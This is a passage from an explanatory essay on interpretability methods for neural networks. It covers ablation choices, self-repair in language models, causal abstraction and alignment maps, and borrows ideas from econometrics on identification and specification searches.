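| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The component carries no information about the prompt, and the rest of the model does as well as it can without it |

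*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these total ablations because the replacement does not depend on x. Noising with a matched prompt is only a partial ablation. The prompt shares most of its words with x, so the inserted activation still carries some information about x.

Later layers may depend on a component's average output as a fixed offset, which zero ablation removes. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used mean ablation instead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes zero ablation as generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

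Replacing a component's output with its mean over a set of reference prompts removes only the information that varies across those prompts. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that a name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

Three invented components show how much the choice can matter. The last four columns give the average squared change in the output Y.

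| Component's activation a | Output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Y = a | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | Y = a² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally often, with a second copy b elsewhere | Y = ab | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The component that always writes 5 carries no information about the prompt, yet setting it to zero does more damage than any other ablation in the table. When Y = a², the output is 1 on every prompt, and mean ablation causes damage only because it inserts 0, a value the component never takes. When Y = ab, a random replacement differs from the second copy half the time, which changes the output from 1 to −1.

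### Lost information and disruption

A drop in performance after a component is removed can have two causes, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later computation would have used. Spoofing happens when the value that replaces the component's output adds information of its own. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the new information may conflict with what other components carry and produce later activations unlike any that arose in training. Only deletion is evidence that the model needed the information the component carried. Spoofing resembles a violation of the exclusion restriction, since the replacement affects the output by a route other than the loss of information.

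Optimal ablation is an attempt to separate the two. It replaces the component with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x; A := a), M(x))],

where M(x) is the model's ordinary prediction and L measures how far the altered prediction departs from it. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same procedure.

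No total ablation can do less damage than a*, the least damaging fixed value. The damage from a random replacement that is independent of the prompt is an average of the damage from the fixed values it can take, so it cannot be lower than the damage from a*. Since a* also carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what a* does to spoofing.

They measured this for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. By this accounting, disruption caused most of the damage that the three older methods measured.

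As Li and Janson acknowledge, the remaining damage does not reflect only lost information, because any constant may convey something to later layers. The search also allows constants that no prompt would produce. In the Y = ab example, the best constant is 0, although a is always +1 or −1. The optimal-ablation score is better read as a rough upper limit on the damage from losing the information. That damage is measured after any compensation by later layers, so a low score does not show that the model ignores the component.

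### When removal changes nothing

*The Hydra Effect* gives two simple models in which removing a component doesn't change the output, for opposite reasons. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x is the component to be removed and normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that can respond to x. In the erasure model, f always equals −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is removed. In the self-repair model, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise, so y is still u after x is set to 0.

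| Output when the researcher removes | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | u |
| x | 0 | u |
| f | u | u |
| x and f | 0 | 0 |

Removing x does not change the output of either model. Yet x normally produces the whole output in the self-repair model, while f cancels everything x contributes in the erasure model. The response of f does not distinguish the models either, because f rises by u in both when x is removed. Removing f, alone and together with x, does distinguish them.

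The erasure model has the same structure as a philosophical example that *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* credits to Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives. The hiker would have died without ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a later component that affects the output, even though removing the earlier one doesn't change the output.

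Self-repair in a real model was first observed in the name task. Wang and colleagues noticed that each type of head in their circuit had several copies, so they removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They traced the output again in the altered model and found the eight backup name movers. They guessed that GPT-2 had learned this robustness from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

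In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as a general explanation. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, the experimenters replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the original top answer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

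In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the result to single heads and ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its influence on later components. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

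Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head in the last layer, in models where no later component can respond, the change in the correct logit is

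(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the logit is 10 and removing a component takes away a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases after zero ablation, and estimated that rescaling might account for 30 percent of the repair of direct effects.

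### Cancellation in newer models

Some more recent models show a related process even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between adjacent layers' contributions. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model used for most of the evidence on backup heads, and from Microsoft's Phi models.

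To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the earlier layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's correction strengthened or weakened almost in proportion, cancelling some directions completely and reinforcing others. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing content, which looks like self-repair. They caution that such extreme settings put the model in states that do not occur in normal use, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

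A small effect from ablating a layer in these models is therefore hard to interpret. The next layer may have replaced the missing content (self-repair), or it may normally delete that content anyway (erasure). A single ablation does not distinguish between the two.

### Removing every attention head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the name task to test whether removing more of a model does more damage. They replaced heads' activations with those from a sentence with three unrelated names. The table shows the average drop in logit difference over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

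| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 26-head circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| 26-head circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. This held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so it is not a product of averaging. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present and lower it by 1.08 when it is absent (the table's figures give 1.07 because of rounding).

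A fall of 4.75 is larger than the intact model's average preference for the right name, so the model ends up favoring the wrong one. Lost information alone can hardly explain this, because ablating every head also removes the information that the circuit's heads carry, yet lowers the preference by only 3.68. The rest of the fall comes from the remaining heads, which push toward the wrong name once the circuit's normal output is gone.

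Researchers often report a circuit's faithfulness, which here depends on the 1.44. That number describes the outside heads only while the circuit is working.

### What would establish necessity?

By the econometric standard, ablation does well at identifying the average effect of a stated replacement on a stated set of prompts. Like the local effect from the draft lottery, this result does not automatically extend to other cases.

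An ablation result can fail to generalize even to reworded prompts. *RESCUE* (2026) studied sets of components whose ablation corrects particular kinds of error. In Qwen3-8B, ablating a set chosen on the original prompts raised the score on rephrased versions of one task from 28 to 42 percent, while ablating a set chosen on the rephrased prompts raised it to 95 percent. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, the original set worked almost as well as the set chosen on the rephrased prompts, with scores of 92 and 96 percent.

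Necessity is a stronger claim, because it means the model could not have produced the behavior without the component. That depends on what else the model could have used, so the researcher has to list the alternatives and state how the experiment treats them. If the alternatives are free to change when the component is removed, the experiment tests whether the model can still produce the behavior. If they are held at their ordinary values, it shows what the component contributed before anything compensated. If they are removed too, it tests whether the model can produce the behavior without any of them.

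Wang and colleagues proposed a demanding version of this idea, called completeness. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, each able to produce the answer alone. C₁ reproduces the model's behavior, so it passes a faithfulness test. But if a researcher removes C₁ from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty, while the model still works because it has C₂. Completeness therefore requires a circuit and the full model to respond similarly to the removal of every subset of the circuit. The name circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst subsets found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the 26 heads did not include every alternative.

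The best argument for ablation is that self-repair usually makes a component look less important than it is. If performance falls anyway, and optimal ablation has removed most of the disruption caused by the intervention itself, the rest of the model did not fully make up for the loss on those prompts. Self-repair is also usually partial, so single ablations still give some information about where to look.

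Group ablations can show more, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for the name movers and their backups. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

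Together these experiments show that the backups compensate for the name movers on this task. Holding the backups at their ordinary outputs removed part of the repair, which would not have happened if their increased activity were incidental. Other heads also compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers, which lower a name's score less when the name movers have not already promoted it.

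Finding such backups requires experiments on a damaged model. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score built from those measurements can distinguish them. Their method measures each candidate's ablation effect with the main group present and again with it removed, then ranks candidates by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. As a control, they removed other groups of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and size of disturbance. The figure dropped to 40 percent, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

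Even a successful group ablation does not show what each member of the group does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup head, L10H2, behaves as its label suggests, contributing 0.05 logits in the intact model and 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Three other backup heads, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, have about the same effect in both cases. They contribute alongside the name movers even in the intact model, so it would be wrong to claim that the model relies on the name movers alone.

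The name task is also unusually well understood, and the method starts from a main group of heads that the researcher already knows. Gong and colleagues tested the method on eight models outside the GPT-2 family, using induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. When added to an incomplete circuit, the heads identified by the method worked better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. In twelve separate tests, they compared the method's rankings with direct measurements of how much each head repaired. The agreement was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match.

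## Can several mechanisms fit the same evidence?

A claim about a mechanism is not identified if a rival explanation passes every test the researcher has run. In the drug example, two accounts of who benefited fit the same recovery rates, and data from more patients would not have shown which was correct. Explanations of a network can disagree about where a computation happens, which algorithm carries it out, or both.

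### Editing and localization

Researchers often find a component that seems to store a fact or govern a behavior, edit it, and take the expected change in output as confirmation that they found the right component. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the locating and editing steps agree. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could already complete correctly.

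To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the subject of the sentence, which usually destroys the right answer, then restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighboring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's probability that returns. To edit a fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model asserts a chosen falsehood. If p is the falsehood's probability before the edit and p′ its probability afterward, the edit's score is

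(p′ − p) / (1 − p).

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score across facts was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

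Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when the edit imitated tracing by forcing the right answer from a noised subject.

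Causal tracing measures where a run carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override that information. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so, but they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the editing argument under the most favorable conditions and found that it still failed. They repeated an earlier truthfulness experiment using Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each of these heads, they added the average difference between its activations on true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, and the same procedure worked much less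 well on random sets of 16 heads.

That comparison is flawed because the edit and the probe came from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe would probably also get a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location by training it to make true answers more probable and false ones less so. These optimized edits worked about as well on the 16 selected heads as edits trained across all the heads, but they often worked just as well on the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Editing any one of five of these heads was as effective as editing all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

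The single-head edits were less local than they sound. Each one wrote to the residual stream through a single head, but its strength could depend on the outputs of every head in that layer. This does not restore support for the original claim, because the strength of the edits at the 16 selected heads could also depend on every head in the layer.

An edit can be confined to a small location and control a behavior about as well as any edit could without the behavior being localized there. Both conditions held for five different heads, and if they were enough to establish localization, each head would have to be the place where truthfulness is located. A successful edit shows only that someone can change the behavior from that location.

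Competing mechanisms can also exist within one small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their activations with values from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba". This usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

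Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was stronger (4 of 13). This difference is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results.

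### Causal abstraction

An explanation usually includes an algorithm as well as a location. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system, such as a network. Roughly, every intervention on the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network, and the two interventions must have matching effects.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂.

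Suppose the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "false". The source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), whose first pair does not match. If the researcher sets Y₁ in the algorithm to its value on the source, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true". To test the network, the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold Y₁ from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention, and it supports the hypothesis if the network's answer also becomes "true".

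The share of such experiments in which the two agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) that researchers use to score distributed alignment search. For a base input b, a source input s and a location V that supposedly holds the variable Y,

IIA = P[N(b; V := V(s)) = A(b; Y := Y(s))],

where N is the network's answer and A is the algorithm's. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, so a researcher can test them all. In a language model, researchers have to sample.

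If the variable does not correspond to particular neurons, the researcher can copy it in new coordinates, as distributed alignment search does. An alignment map, φ, turns an activation into these coordinates. It must be reversible but need not be linear. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions establishes where the network represents each variable only if the researcher also assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables.

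### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits by running each subset of the network's units and connections as a separate network. They kept the 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. For each of these circuits, they then worked forward layer by layer, listing every logic gate consistent with each unit's activations. They found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

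The other search began with algorithms. Of the 56 limited-depth formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation, the researchers tested two on this network. For each formula, they looked for groups of units whose activations could stand for its intermediate values with an IIA of 1. Both formulas had such perfect mappings onto the network, 159 in total after the researchers discarded redundant ones.

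An invented network shows how two different algorithms can pass the same circuit test. The network has two inputs, a and b, and four hidden units, p, q, r and s. Its output is p + q + r − 2s, and any value above 0.5 counts as "true".

| Input (a, b) | p: a but not b | q: b but not a | r: a + b | s: both | p + q | r − 2s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
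| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When run alone, the circuit made of p and q computes "a but not b, or b but not a", and the circuit made of r and s computes "at least one of a and b, but not both". Both circuits reproduce the network's outputs perfectly, so running them alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

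When Méloux and colleagues increased the networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect mapping. Some of these circuits exist for combinatorial reasons, because adding one harmless unit to a circuit produces another circuit. But Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms with equally good scores. They doubt that preferring small circuits would solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for using one extra unit.

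It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

### With flexible maps, any algorithm fits

An alignment map can create a variable that the system never computes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a system for hierarchical equality that computes whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No step checks the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when the first result equals the final answer, so a map that combines those two values produces a variable for the second pair. Under this map,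 the system counts as implementing the original algorithm, which checks both pairs and compares the results.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
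2. Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish every input.
3. In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's activation always determines the input, a powerful enough map can recover which base and source the researcher has combined, and therefore which answer the algorithm predicts. Since some activation produces that answer, the map can be built to return that activation. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

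They therefore tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks as φ. On hierarchical equality, a linear map had much lower IIA in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would normally suggest the variables were hard to find there. A non-linear map had almost perfect IIA in every layer. It also reached more than 80 percent IIA in a network with random weights.

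On the name task, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm whose single intermediate variable records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent in untrained models of every size, even though untrained models cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score from such a map is therefore no evidence that the model uses the variable.

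The maps worked on new sentences containing familiar names, but IIA was low when the test names had not appeared in training. A map that had captured how the model represents name order should also work for new names.

### Causal scrubbing

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, proposed a way to test a hypothesis about an entire computation. The hypothesis specifies what information each part of the model carries and how later parts combine it, which implies that many activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head carries only whether the first name repeats, we should be able to swap its activations between any two sentences where the first name repeats.

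Causal scrubbing makes these swaps throughout the model, working back from the output to the input. It replaces any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random prompts. If average performance falls substantially, the hypothesis omits information that the model uses.

Passing the test is weaker evidence, because several kinds of false hypothesis can also pass. A vague hypothesis allows few swaps. A hypothesis that every activation depends on every detail of the prompt allows none, so it passes automatically even if most of those details are irrelevant. Hypotheses about two different properties also allow the same swaps if those properties always occur together in the test prompts. For example, if the first name repeats exactly when a sentence mentions a store, scrubbing cannot show whether a head carries name order or the presence of a store.

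Errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose the logit difference on each prompt is 2 + s, where one component sets s to +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. A researcher who believes the component is irrelevant replaces s with its value from a random prompt. The logit difference then changes by 2 on about half the prompts, but its average is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes a test that compares only averages. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would reveal the error.

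### Restricting the maps

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, since unrestricted ones can fit anything. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the model represents the relevant features linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the restriction as part of the claim, because on their account a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. If a paper does not state and defend the class of maps it permits, part of its claim is unspecified.

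The assumption that models represent causal variables linearly has to be defended with something other than a good fit. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks that found useful linear structure, but those studies assumed that any such structure would be linear. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, by contrast, store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

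Restricting the maps helps with untrained models. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while the most flexible maps were almost perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so a linear map may also learn some of the task.

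Linear maps can also connect features that the model keeps separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that combines the two can make the subject's gender appear to determine the verb.

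A linear map can turn a difference in gender into a change in the verb's number. Suppose the activation is (gender, number), with −1 for male or singular and +1 for female or plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). The map can read the difference in gender, which is 2, and write it along (1, 1). The patch then adds (2, 2) to the first activation, which becomes (1, 1), and the next verb changes from "is" to "are". A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can transfer at most half the gender difference to number, as in the two-coordinate illusion.

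In this invented case, ordinary outputs would expose the error, because the unpatched model writes "is" after both subjects. But *Parasite Features* also reports that distributed alignment search found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps in those experiments were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Restricting the allowed mappings does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found 159 perfect mappings. Wang and Veitch restricted edits to one head and found five that worked. Such restrictions rule out the most artificial explanations, but researchers need other evidence to choose among the rest.

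### Reporting what the rivals share

When several explanations fit the evidence, a researcher may still be able to draw a conclusion that holds under all of them. The economist Charles Manski developed this idea, called partial identification, from around 1990. The researcher reports every value that fits the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend, rather than adding assumptions until only one value remains.

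Suppose 80 percent of treated patients and 30 percent of untreated patients recover in a randomized trial. Say the drug helped a patient if they would recover only with treatment. The share of patients it helped is at least 50 percent, the difference between the two recovery rates, and at most 70 percent, because 30 percent would have recovered without the drug. The trial cannot identify the exact share within that range.

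Joshi and colleagues apply a similar idea to interpretability. Evidence may identify a class of explanations without identifying which member is correct. It still identifies any quantity that is the same for every member. How useful this is depends on what the members have in common.

In Yavuz's experiments, the model strongly preferred the right answer in 13 cases. In 9 of them, any two subsets of the 12 selected neurons that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. This rules out two non-overlapping groups among those 12 that each change the answer, but it doesn't single out one subset. It also doesn't show that any one neuron belongs to every successful subset, because different pairs may share different neurons.

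In the other examples, the candidate mechanisms share less, so researchers have less to report. Wang and Veitch's five heads have little in common beyond writing to the residual stream. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm for the task fits the evidence, so the candidates share only their answers on ordinary inputs, which the researcher already knew. Circuits found with different settings may share even less, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

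### Choosing an intervention that separates the rivals

If two explanations have passed the same tests, the researcher can look for an experiment in which they predict different results. Joshi and colleagues compare rival explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet.

In the four-unit XOR network, both circuits, p with q and r with s, reproduce the network's answers when run alone. For the input (1, 0), the answer is "true". Copying p from the input (0, 0) sets it to 0 and lowers the output from 2 to 1, which still counts as "true" because r and s also produce the answer. If p and q were the whole mechanism, the answer would have become "false". Copying r instead has the same result, so r and s are not the whole mechanism either. The two circuits run in parallel, which testing either one alone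 could not have shown.

Yavuz used the same strategy on a set of multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The effects of individual neurons were almost exactly additive, and zeroing the same group also reduced the preference on reworded and new questions. The neurons might carry information about the particular question, or they might supply a nearly constant signal that later layers need, like the component that always writes 5. To test this, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with values from questions about other capitals. The model's preference barely changed, which supports the constant-signal explanation.

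This approach requires a list of rival mechanisms and an intervention for which they predict different results. Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings all had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, so more interventions of the same type would not separate them. A different kind of intervention might, but it would put the network in a less natural state, and the researcher would have to argue that its behavior in that state is relevant. Testing on new names was enough to reject the learned non-linear map, though the theorem implies that some other map would also fit those names.

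In Hase and colleagues' experiments, tracing and editing disagreed because they measure different things. No further experiment can show which is right until the researcher specifies what "where the fact is stored" means.

### Descriptions that do not compete

Some mechanisms that seem to be rivals are both correct because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of Adam, a method for training networks that is also a version of a more general method, stochastic gradient descent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that more than one valid map can exist between a detailed causal model and a simpler one.

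Two descriptions are compatible in this way if ignoring or merging variables in one gives the other. For hierarchical equality, one algorithm checks both pairs and compares the results, while another checks the first pair and then computes the answer in a single step. The second algorithm is the first without Y₂, the result of checking the second pair. A network that implements the first therefore also implements the second, and there is no need to choose between them.

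The two XOR algorithms fail this test, so neither is a less detailed version of the other. The values of "a but not b" and "b but not a" are both 0 on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they don't determine whether at least one input is true. Likewise, "at least one" and "both" have the same values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't determine which input is true. Méloux and colleagues held the behavior and the type of explanation fixed, so different levels of detail do not account for most of the competing explanations they counted.

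They also consider a more pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict or control behavior. That is reasonable for some purposes. A developer who wants more truthful answers can edit any of the five heads that Wang and Veitch found. But a developer who wants to detect untruthful answers by monitoring one head needs to know that the model cannot produce them without using that head, and a successful edit there doesn't show this.

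## How much does a finding depend on the analyst's choices?

Two researchers can study the same behavior in the same model, make different but defensible choices, and report different mechanisms. A reader who sees only one report cannot tell how much of the result comes from the researcher's choices rather than the model. Economists have argued about this problem since the early 1980s, when it mostly concerned which variables to include in a regression.

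### Leamer and the death penalty

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fitted many statistical models, perhaps thousands, and reported the one or few they liked best. The usual standard errors assume that the researcher settled on a model before seeing the data, so they are not valid after such a search.

Leamer's main example was whether executions deter murder. The data covered 44 American states in 1950 and included three groups of explanatory variables: punishment (such as the share of murder convictions that led to execution), economic conditions (such as unemployment) and social conditions (such as the share of people living in cities). A regression with all of them implied that each additional execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7.

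Leamer then imagined five researchers with different views about why people kill. Each is sure that certain variables belong in the regression, but would drop the others or replace them with any weighted combination of them. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could obtain, in murders per additional execution. Negative numbers mean executions prevent murders.

| Imagined researcher | Variables that must stay | Lowest | Highest |
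|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

The right winger and the rational maximizer would find a deterrent effect however they treated the doubtful variables, but the other three could find that executions increase murder. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data was too fragile to believe, even before considering that states with more murders might use the death penalty more in response. He asked economists to report how their conclusions change across a range of assumptions, instead of reporting a few alternative regressions.

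Critics objected that the range is itself arbitrary. McAleer and Pagan, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, showed that Leamer's extreme bounds are functions of a standard F-statistic for dropping variables, and argued that they are arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting. The table illustrates this, since the range is about 6 murders wide for the rational maximizer and 38 for the bleeding heart. Isaac Ehrlich and Zhiqiang Liu, in *Sensitivity Analyses of the Deterrence Hypothesis*, applied the method to well-known models of demand, production and investment in skills to illustrate what they considered its inherent flaws, and proposed a sensitivity analysis guided by economic theory instead.

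### Better designs or better searches?

In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Angrist and Pischke accepted much of Leamer's diagnosis but argued that better research designs had done more to solve the problem than more systematic searches over specifications. If a lottery determines draft eligibility, the estimate should not depend much on which control variables the researcher includes.

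Leamer (2010), in *Tantalus on the Road to Asymptopia*, wrote that this case impressed him at first, but that he might have been carried away. He still thought that studies with random assignment needed sensitivity analysis. Sims (2010), in *But Economics Is Not an Experimental Science*, was harsher, calling natural experiments "rhetorical devices" that economists often use to avoid real econometric difficulties. He accepted that they can be useful when applied well.

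Leamer's 1983 article had already explained why an experiment does not remove the problem entirely. It divides the uncertainty in an estimate into sampling uncertainty, S, which shrinks as the sample grows, and misspecification uncertainty, M, which comes from flaws in the model or the experiment and does not shrink with sample size. On Leamer's account, randomization makes M small but never zero. In his illustration, a room full of volunteers measures a coin with rulers and gets 1.325 millimeters, with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but the rulers are too inaccurate for this to help, and buying a micrometer would be better.

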